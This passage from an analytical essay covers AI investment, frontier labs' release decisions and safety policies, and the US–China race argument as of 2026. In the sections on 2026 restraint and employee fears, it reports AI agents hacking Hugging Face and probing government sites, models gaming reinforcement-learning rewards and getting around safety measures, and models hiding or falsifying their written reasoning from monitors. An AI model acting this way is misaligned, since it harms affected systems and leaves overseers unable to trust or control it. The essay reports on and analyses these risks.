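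Google and Amazon can't learn much from Apple's experiment about what they should do, because Apple makes most of its money from devices and has no large cloud business to lose. Thompson also argued that by the time a company can confirm that AI threatens its existence, it is too late to respond. If he is right, Apple's rivals will have to choose before they see the results of its experiment. Apple's decision at least shows that leaders can look at the same technology and the same spending by rivals and decide not to join in.

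### Whether it is a bubble

In a bubble, investors pay more for something than its future returns can justify, and lose money when they realise this. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) credits AI investment with supporting global growth and does not predict that AI will fail, but it warns that the financing has become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so trouble in one place is more likely to spread to others. If investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue, the hyperscalers could struggle to meet their commitments. The Bank also thinks that borrowing on this scale may be raising interest rates around the world. If so, governments and households are paying part of the cost of the boom, which the companies have no reason to include in their calculations.

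Expectations could change quickly. In the week before the report came out on 26 November, companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value, although prices later partly recovered.

Zuckerberg said in 2025 that there might be no collapse if models kept improving and demand kept growing. Both happened over the following year. This makes a bubble only slightly less likely than it seemed then, because demand usually grows until shortly before a bubble bursts.

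Companies can also build too much without panicking or misjudging demand. Suppose four companies correctly expect the market for AI computing to reach $1 trillion, and each reasonably hopes to win 40% of it. If each builds enough to serve $400 billion of demand, together they can serve $1.6 trillion, and more than a third of that capacity will stand idle or sell cheaply. Better forecasts of demand would not have helped, because the companies misjudged their rivals.

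How much a mistake costs depends on how long the equipment lasts. Zuckerberg noted that the companies that failed in earlier booms, such as the railway boom, left valuable assets behind. Data centres will leave less of value. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally lasts six years. The rest went on data centres, which last from seven to 40 years. If Google divides its $200 billion for 2026 in the same way, the servers and networking equipment alone will add about $22 billion to its costs every year for six years. If demand arrived five years late, the servers would be nearly worn out, though the buildings would still be useful.

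A bubble would mean the leaders were wrong about returns, but they could still be right about how AI will change the world. Investors in technology companies lost more than $5 trillion when the dot-com boom collapsed, yet many of them had been right that the internet would change business and everyday life. They were wrong about how soon it would make money and for whom. AI's leaders could also be right about returns and wrong about AI's effects. For example, Amazon's cloud business could meet its forecast and reach a trillion dollars of revenue by running AI systems that nobody can reliably control.

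A crash could also change who controls AI. Zuckerberg said that Meta's survival did not depend on AI's success, but that OpenAI and Anthropic needed to keep raising money, which depended partly on conditions outside their control. If that money ran out, the hyperscalers would be well placed to buy the smaller companies' staff and technology. Slowing AI development might be easier with fewer competitors, but fewer people would decide whether to do it.

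### The companies that buy AI

The cloud companies' calculations are only as reliable as their customers' judgement, and most of the chief executives in IBM's survey admitted to investing in some technologies before they clearly understood their value. IBM sells AI and consulting, so it gains when executives worry about falling behind and when their projects disappoint and they need help. Its finding that most AI projects had fallen short is therefore less damaging to its interests than it looks.

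A gloomier study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in August 2025 found that 95% of companies' AI pilot programmes failed to deliver a return, although companies had put more than $40 billion into them, according to Lazarus. The two studies measure different things, since IBM asked whether projects had brought the return executives expected and MIT looked at pilots, which companies run to find out whether something works.

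A high failure rate among pilots can result from calculation as well as panic. A company that runs 20 pilots at $1 million each and earns $30 million from the only one that succeeds makes a $10 million profit, even though 95% of its pilots failed. To show panic, a survey would have to find companies that kept paying for projects that had failed, or that never checked whether they had worked. The MIT study also describes what companies could do with the models of early 2025, which were much weaker than today's.

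The buyers' motives matter to the companies that build data centres. When a retailer buys AI because its competitors have, Amazon or Microsoft sees the order as ordinary demand. The cloud company may then plan its spending carefully, but using a demand figure that partly reflects its customers' fear of being left behind. If the buyers were only copying one another, public bad news could make many of them stop at about the same time, while the cloud companies' contracts for chips and buildings would continue for years.

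The MIT study was bad news of this kind. It received so much attention that Deutsche Bank called the season "the summer AI turned ugly". But customers kept buying, and a year later the cloud companies still could not keep up with orders. That counts against simple copying. Many buyers may have found AI useful, or they may have feared a failed project less than having no AI project to show their boards.

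## Release decisions and safety promises under competition

After a company has paid for its data centres and trained a model, it still has to decide when to release the model to the public. Waiting gives the company time to find dangers, but rivals may win customers in the meantime.

### Four releases

Anthropic had a first version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022 and could have released it before ChatGPT. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the release by roughly six months. The technology was so new that Anthropic was unsure how safe it was, and it did not want to "kick off a race". No chatbot had yet become a mass-market success, so waiting was probably easier than it has been for any frontier AI company since.

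OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The New York Times reported the following February that the company's executives had meant to wait for a stronger model, GPT-4, but that some worried a rival would release a chatbot first. Staff had about two weeks to adapt an existing model. More than a million people signed up within five days of the release, far more than OpenAI had expected. If the report is right, OpenAI chose the date out of fear of being left behind, although nobody there knew how much competition the release would set off.

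Once ChatGPT was out, Anthropic could no longer prevent a race by waiting, and it released Claude in March 2023. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which Toner co-wrote while on OpenAI's board, treated Anthropic's delay as a costly signal because the company had given up an early lead to avoid encouraging others to cut corners. This may overstate how costly the signal was, since that depends on what Anthropic expected to lose. If OpenAI did not foresee ChatGPT's success, Anthropic probably did not foresee how much it was giving up either.

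Google had built a similar chatbot before ChatGPT but had not opened it to the general public. In December 2022, the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google announced a rival product, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Its promotional material contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. In April 2023, Bloomberg reported that employees who tested Bard had begged the company not to launch it, and that the head of Google's AI governance team had overruled reviewers who thought it wasn't ready. She replied that a group of senior leaders had made the decision and had approved only a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards.

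Google's managers can't have acted out of ignorance, since their own staff had told them what was wrong. But because the harm they risked was mostly false answers and embarrassment, their decision shows only that a company will release a flawed product to keep up with a rival, not that it would release a catastrophic one.

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for serious dangers into a single week to meet its May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. It presented the model one day before Google's annual developer conference, and the Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to get ahead of Google. The problem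 may have continued, since The Decoder mentions reports from around April 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

OpenAI could not have learned everything from more testing. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people have used it. But a company that cuts its tests to a week has chosen to learn less than it could, so rivalry can weaken a leader's understanding as well as their freedom to act on it.

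### Promises made in advance

A frontier safety policy is a document in which a company names the dangerous abilities it will test for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. In a post explaining its policy, Anthropic (2026) calls these "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to add stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. The company settled these rules before it had a finished model to sell.

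Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate precautions in place before a model reached the next level of danger. The original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

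OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have strong enough safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must protect against that danger even during development. OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards a Critical model needs. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, but only where the harm could reach thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

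These promises changed what the companies did. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better systems for blocking dangerous requests about weapons, and it activated its stricter safeguards in May 2025. It also credits such policies with helping to inform laws in California, New York and the European Union that require companies to publish their safety frameworks. But OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires, and it has no obvious legal duty to keep those practices.

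### What happens if a rival is less careful

OpenAI's framework of 15 April 2025 lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. The company wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" in that case. It would first have to confirm what the rival had done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

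OpenAI argues that its safeguards do less good once a similar model is available without them. The argument is fairly convincing for misuse. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one model, so a second one with the same abilities adds little danger.

The argument that a second careless company adds little danger is much less convincing for accidents, because each company's AI systems could escape human control separately. If each careless company had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, two would create a risk of almost 10%, and five a risk of about 23%. The second company would add nearly as much danger as the first. If OpenAI strictly applied its own condition about overall risk, it could seldom use the clause for this kind of danger, but the clause covers self-improving AI as well as weapons.

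Critics including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, singled out this clause, according to Fortune (2025). The obvious objection is that it lets the least careful company set the standard. OpenAI responds that it would always stay safer than that company, but being only slightly safer than a reckless rival might not be very safe.

The people who would decide whether to use the clause are themselves under competitive pressure. OpenAI's safety advisers make recommendations, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he chooses, makes the final decision. The board can reverse it, though the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 found it hard to overrule him.

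### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety policy with one that no longer promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. The new policy separates the precautions Anthropic will take on its own from those it thinks the whole industry needs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, says of the second group that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

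Anthropic gives three reasons:

1. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that stronger models existed by the end.
2. Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade others to act, but uncertain results made a weak case.
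3. Some of the strictest precautions may be impossible for one company. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that nobody could yet fully protect a model's weights from the world's most capable hackers, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

Anthropic also argues that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic admits that this situation had not yet arisen. It changed the promise because it expected pressure.

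Anthropic replaced the old promise with commitments that depend on its rivals. The commitments in the first two rows apply only to models it calls "highly capable", meaning those that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead |
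| Every rival with such a model can show that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
| A rival finds a better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one rival is careless | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider pausing" |

The last row describes the most dangerous kind of race, which none of the scenarios in Anthropic's policy covers. In *Racing to the Precipice*, too, the leading team can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. The second row is more hopeful because Anthropic offers to hold back if it is sure the others are doing the same, as a company in a stag hunt should. But Anthropic would need strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and one secretive company could prevent it from getting that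 evidence.

Critics can answer that a promise to pause is useful because it binds a company when pausing would hurt its business. According to Semafor, an Anthropic board member wrote that the new policy avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to a mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. In March 2025, Amodei said of his company's record, "so far, fingers crossed, I think our commitments have held up pretty well." Anthropic dropped the pause commitment 11 months later, before it had been tested.

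Anthropic had left its highest safety levels largely undefined, so it could have taken the less honest option of keeping the promise on paper and filling in easy requirements later. It says it rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's spirit. It also agreed to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by citing what rivals are doing, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees its mission, must both approve. This check is stronger than the one in OpenAI's clause because the chief executive can't make the decision alone.

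The change is good evidence that a company can understand a danger and still feel unable to act on it alone. Anthropic explained this reasoning in a public document, even though doing so invited the accusation that it had broken its word.

### Holding back in 2026

Six weeks after dropping the promise, Anthropic withheld a model, Claude Mythos, from the general public anyway. On 7 April, it disclosed the model's hacking abilities. Mythos had found flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool.

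Anthropic gave up sales because it knew about a specific danger. It could also expect the restriction to end, because software companies can repair flaws once they know about them. By 12 June, when the government ordered Anthropic to withdraw its two best models, the company was already offering Fable 5, a safeguarded model related to Mythos, for general use. Anthropic had delayed wide access to this kind of model by about two months at most.

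OpenAI slowed down after an accident in July, when its agents hacked Hugging Face. It stopped some research at once and later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI had tools that might have caught the agents but was not using them on that test because it had underestimated the model, its chief scientist admitted (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

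The pause was temporary, but the new monitoring is ongoing. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A rival without monitoring could do the same work with about a sixth less computing power. A company that keeps up such precautions for years gives up more than one that pauses for two weeks.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had Critical hacking abilities, and it slowed the model's development, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards on 3 September, 27 days after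 its first warning.

The framework worked to the extent that it made OpenAI slow down before anyone outside the company had used the model. But in 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It announced a rewrite only on 18 August 2026, when Astra might already have reached that level. The day before, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for this work. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

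When OpenAI paused training for the second time, in late September, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The company also expected to need more pauses as AI developed.

### What employees fear

By November, the argument inside Anthropic and OpenAI had shifted to unreleased models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Madison Mills of Axios (2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

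The sources had two main technical worries. The first was that reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward, including by getting around safety measures. The second was about models' written reasoning, which companies have relied on reading to catch bad behaviour. The sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people checking.

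Some employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests. It cited its delay in pre-training a recent model.

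Two dozen anonymous sources can't show what most of the companies' thousands of employees think, and worried employees have more reason to call a reporter than contented ones. But the story fits what others have said openly, including OpenAI's chief scientist and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Neither company denied in its published response that it had models it could not yet release safely.

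Anthropic's reply also identifies a weakness in a proposal to keep the strongest models inside the companies. That would protect the public from misuse, but the agents that hacked Hugging Face were running on unreleased models. A company can also use an unreleased model to build the next one. It gives up sales but may keep its research lead, so its rivals have little reason to slow down. The secrecy would also make pacing harder, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

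### Whether concrete danger slows companies more

The companies' restraint in 2026 followed specific evidence that a model could do serious harm soon. Anthropic had seen Mythos find security flaws, and OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. Long-run fears have had less effect on releases. Anthropic has kept releasing models despite Amodei's high estimate of the chance of catastrophe. In his November essay, Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not say what evidence would convince him.

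Concrete dangers are easier to act on because a company can tell when it has dealt with them. OpenAI could add safeguards to Astra, test them and set a release date. No test shows that increasingly powerful models will stay under human control for the next ten years, so a company that paused over that risk would not know when to start again. Its leaders would also find the delay harder to defend to investors than one that followed a break-in.

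Anthropic's first Claude model is the best counterexample. Anthropic delayed its release for six months, the longest of these delays, although the dangers were vague: the technology was unfamiliar, and a race had not yet begun. Anthropic had no very successful rival chatbot to catch up with, which suggests that the strength of competition matters at least as much as how clear the danger is. Anthropic's stricter safeguards of May 2025 are another exception, because it adopted them without proof that its models could help make biological weapons, but it could do so at what it called reasonable cost and without stopping development.

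Altman said that OpenAI's summer pause followed a series of research findings, not one decisive event. He said the findings showed varying degrees of misalignment as models improved faster than expected. *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, the Chinese-language report by 杨 that includes his remarks, also calls the Hugging Face hack one of the direct triggers. Both explanations may be true, but OpenAI announced the slowdown only after the hack, so outsiders can't tell whether the findings alone would have led OpenAI to slow down.

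Companies do not always delay a release much, even when the danger is concrete. Google launched Bard despite its known faults, and OpenAI released Astra within a month of warning about its hacking abilities. Companies have held back most readily when the danger was clear, the remedy was within their means and they did not expect to fall far behind competitors. The risk of losing control of a much stronger AI system might meet none of these conditions until it was too late.

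The public record may be missing some cases of restraint, because a company that abandoned a model over long-run fears would have little reason to tell its competitors. The models that Mills' sources described could test the pattern, if their developers say enough about them. If Anthropic or OpenAI withholds one for a year even though it has caused no accident and a rival has released something similar, that would be strong evidence that concern about long-run danger can outweigh the fear of being left behind.

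## The race with China as a reason for speed

If Anthropic and OpenAI both held back their strongest models for a year, Chinese companies could use the time to catch up. American executives and officials often give this as their reason for not slowing down. Their argument has five steps:

1. Chinese AI is close behind American AI.
2. China would keep going if the United States slowed down.
3. Whichever country leads will gain a lasting advantage.
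4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the extra danger from American haste.
5. Slowing down is therefore more dangerous than hurrying.

Few people set out every step. Vice President JD Vance combined most of them when he worried that if America paused to work on safety, people could find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by the People's Republic of China. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes this remark and a blunter one about military AI from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth's claim is close to the fourth premise.

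### How close China is

In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It came fourth out of 189 models in tests by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, by the Chinese commentator 周 (2026). GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one test of finding security flaws. The US government had made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot and Zhipu both published their models' weights, as DeepSeek did with its V4 Pro in August. These models cost a fraction as much to use as comparable American ones.

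周 concludes that the gap keeps narrowing, but he picked tests on which Chinese models did well. Fable 5 was back on sale by July, so Opus 4.8 was not Anthropic's best model then. In early September, OpenAI and Anthropic released even stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the models are, and it leaves out models that companies haven't released.

Time is a more useful measure of the gap. OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024. DeepSeek matched the approach four months later with R1. Arbel and Tokson argue that o1 helped rivals by proving that the approach worked, so they knew where to put their effort.

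Chinese companies have also copied more directly, through distillation. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax held more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If much of China's progress comes from following American companies, slowing those companies would also slow China somewhat. Nobody knows by how much, and Chinese researchers have plenty of ideas of their own.

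Not all American officials describe the gap with China as small. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put China second and "trailing substantially" in a clip that opens Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* In the next clip, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the United States "cannot lose" the AI arms race. Both could be right, but if Bessent is, the United States has some room to be careful.

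### Whether China would keep going

China's government has given no sign that it would stop because America did. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, according to the state news agency 新华社's *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026). Chinese companies would also still have customers to win and competitors at home if OpenAI paused.

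But continuing with AI is different from racing to AGI. China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It is mostly about getting existing AI into as many industries as possible. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's robot installations are consistent with this focus on industry. Its factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China, the United States, and the AI Race*.

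China's AI companies are more ambitious than its government's plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) writes that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and gives the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, accepts that China is ahead in spreading AI through its society but denies that China has played down AGI as a goal.

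The second premise is therefore probably true of a slowdown by the United States alone. It does not cover what China would do if both countries agreed to slow down and could check on each other.

### Whether a lead would last

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the third premise the "dominance doctrine". According to this doctrine, whoever first reaches recursive self-improvement will keep pulling further ahead, and could then design weapons no rival could resist. In the extreme version, the leader could also use force or threats to stop every other country's AI programme.

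A small lead could matter a great deal if AI speeds up research. Suppose one country is three months ahead of another on the same path. If AI makes research ten times faster, those three months will contain as much progress as two and a half years did before. But the second country will reach the same point three months later. The advantage will last only if the leader uses those months to stop its rival or the rival lacks the chips to follow.

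Arbel and Tokson make a similar point about the word "race". The race to the Moon had a finish line, but competition in AI has none unless one side conquers the other, destroys its ability to do research or threatens it with annihilation. They also expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow progress, which would give the second country time to catch up. They concede that some leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips, but say those leads depended on factories and skills that are hard to copy.

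Anthropic once told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", according to a TechCrunch report that Amadori and colleagues cite. So far, others have kept catching up. Meta went from the disappointing Llama 4 to a frontier model in about 18 months, and Kimi K3 came fourth. The prediction may still come true, since AI has only recently begun to do much of the research.

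The first and third premises are also in some tension. If China stays close because ideas leak and models are easy to copy, an American lead is unlikely to last for the same reason. Anyone who holds both premises has to believe that something will soon stop the leaking or make it too slow to matter. Recursive self-improvement might do this, so the argument depends heavily on it.

### Racing now to slow down later

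In a more careful version of the argument, moving fast now gives a country time for safety work later. Aschenbrenner wrote that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it at the critical moment and use the time for alignment. A country level with its rival does not have that time.

How much this improves safety depends on the size of the lead. If China is four months behind, the United States can pause for about four months before China catches up, but Lifland thinks that making the risk very low would take many years. The leader also has to be willing to give up its lead, which may be hard for a government that has hurried for years out of fear of China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the Trump administration would be willing, because it has said it wants global dominance in AI but has shown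 little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

The fourth premise depends on how the risk of a Chinese lead compares with the risk of losing control of AI. Suppose hurrying lowers the chance of a Chinese lead by 20 percentage points but raises the chance of losing control by 10 points. Hurrying is then safer only if a Chinese lead would be more than half as bad as losing control. People who think losing control would kill everyone rarely believe a Chinese lead would be that bad, though people who think a Chinese victory would mean permanent dictatorship sometimes do. However, the Chinese government could also lose control of its AI, so a reckless Chinese lead would carry both dangers.

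### The case that the race is American

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, made the best-known case against the race story in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He calls it plausible that AI could one day let a leader keep its position indefinitely, but he disputes the claim that China is racing for such an advantage. Rendall and colleagues quote a later version of the paper, in which he concludes that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

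He and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, expanded on this in The Wire China. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and that China had started nothing like a Manhattan Project to build it. They argued that American companies were racing one another to AGI and using the threat of Chinese AGI as a justification.

Much of the evidence concerns who gained from talk of a race with China. In 2017, two years after proposing his own "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk, Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete with it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI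 mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI".

Ó hÉigeartaigh co-operated with Transformer on its article and co-wrote the research behind it, so the article is not independent support for his view. But it criticises think tanks that share a funder with Transformer, which is a sign of good faith.

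The strongest replies concern what has changed since 2025. That year, Chinese companies looked well behind and mostly interested in applications. By the summer of 2026, they were publishing models that beat some of America's best on particular tests, and talking about AI that trains itself. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes them as playing "a different game" from the Americans but also rushing to build world-class models. A company can reach AGI while competing for ordinary customers, regardless of its government's plans.

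Another reply is that comparisons of company funding leave out what the Chinese state provides. Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion by May 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Chinese state policies increase the supply of computing power and data for companies of every size, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke acknowledge, and a national programme directs data centres to regions rich in renewable energy. If the government changed its mind about AGI, it could use some of these resources to train frontier models. According to Transformer, however, the government has not yet made any concerted effort to pool its computing power, which a state-led project would need.

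Claims about the size of Chinese spending need checking. When Wang ran Scale AI, which was selling AI to the Pentagon, he told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The four American hyperscalers alone plan to spend over $700 billion in 2026, so China would have to spend more than $2 trillion for the claim to be true of total spending that year.

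### What the officials know

Officials mean different things by the race with China. Several senior officials under President Biden feared that China would reach AGI first and dominate permanently. Before AI's mathematical breakthroughs of September 2026, Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the Trump White House, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For David Sacks, winning means that the world runs on American chips and software. That is a reason to sell quickly, but not to fear that a six-week delay would ruin America's future.

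Trump has mostly talked about winning. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he said in September 2026. That month he also rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown and said that people were exaggerating the danger, according to *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (郑, 2026). On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He also said that superintelligence "may be too super."

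These remarks suggest that Trump had begun to take the danger more seriously, but they don't show how well he understands it. Hegseth's remark is more revealing, because it shows that he knew about the risk of imperfect alignment and judged it smaller than the risk of delay. Vance, too, could worry about Chinese AI while knowing about the danger. All three may have been well briefed and still given priority to the race with China.

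Four days before Trump spoke, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a long essay by 青原 (2026) on the global governance of AI, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*. 青原 wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

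The passage is short, and most of the essay covers other matters, such as deepfakes, attacks on power grids and the gap between rich and poor countries. Its remedies include keeping AI under human control and leaving industry room to experiment, but not slowing down. Some Chinese readers also take the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

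Still, the essay is not the only evidence. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that China's latest AI safety framework warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend". According to 郑, the framework also lists models that deceive their testers or break out of isolation among the risks to watch for. These warnings are hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody in Beijing thinks about losing control. But this evidence doesn't show that Chinese officials understand the danger better than American ones, since a carefully edited essay will look more thoughtful than a president's remarks to reporters.

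### How a mistaken belief can create a race

Even if China was not racing in 2025, American fear that it was could make it start. Arbel and Tokson describe this as a security dilemma, in which each country sees the other's defensive steps as a threat. The United States restricts chip sales because it believes China is racing. China then builds its own chips and looks for ways to push back, and Americans take this as proof that they were right. In *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, Rhodium Group calls the result a "snowball effect" and warns that it could extend to Taiwan.

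Even someone who weighs evidence carefully can easily make this mistake. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30% chance that China is racing to AGI, then learns that it is investing heavily in making AI chips. This investment is 90% likely if China is racing. But it is also 80% likely if China isn't, because export controls keep China from buying the chips and it has to make its own. The news should raise the official's estimate only to about 33%. An official who forgets the controls, and thinks the investment is only 20% likely if China isn't racing, will raise the estimate to about 66% and may ask for tighter controls.

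There are signs of this process on the Chinese side. 青原 says that unilateral export controls have damaged trust and made it harder to co-operate on military AI and joint risk assessment. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the first line of the American AI plan, which declares a race for global dominance, had made life difficult for people in China who wanted safety rules. Trump himself said "America is the country that started the AI race" in a speech quoted in *Please don’t win the AI race*.

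### Sincere, accurate and useful fears

A fear of China can be sincere, accurate or useful to the person who expresses it, and each needs separate evidence. Sacrifices the person makes because of the fear are evidence that it is sincere. Its accuracy depends on China's models, chips and plans, and its usefulness depends on what the person gains if others share it.

Aschenbrenner's fear was useful to him, because he set up a fund that now reportedly manages $1.5 billion and invests in the energy, chips and data centres he had urged America to build. It was probably also sincere, since people seldom bet so much on a claim they think is false. But neither his profits nor his sincerity is evidence of whether China will make an all-out attempt to build AGI.

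The critics' evidence needs the same care. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the race with China "a critical asset for US AI firms", and the lobbying record supports this. But a warning can be useful to a company and still be true. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence about Chinese policy bears on whether the warning is true, and is the part of his case that newer models and plans could overturn. Kimi K3's ranking supports the claim that China is close, but it doesn't show that Altman believed what he told intelligence officials nine years earlier, or that OpenAI needs looser copyright rules.

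US policy gives mixed evidence of whether officials fear China as much as they say. Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. Officials who thought the country's survival depended on staying ahead would be unlikely to let its rival buy the means to catch up. Sacks argues that without the sales, Chinese companies would have more reason to develop their own chips. Even if the sales show that officials are less afraid than they say, China could still be catching up.

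Warnings about AI itself need the same scrutiny. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *Is AI really getting out of control?* that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not let it become a pretext for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. The *Qiushi* essay is useful to China, too, because it pairs its warning with criticism of export controls and praise for a new AI organisation based in Shanghai.

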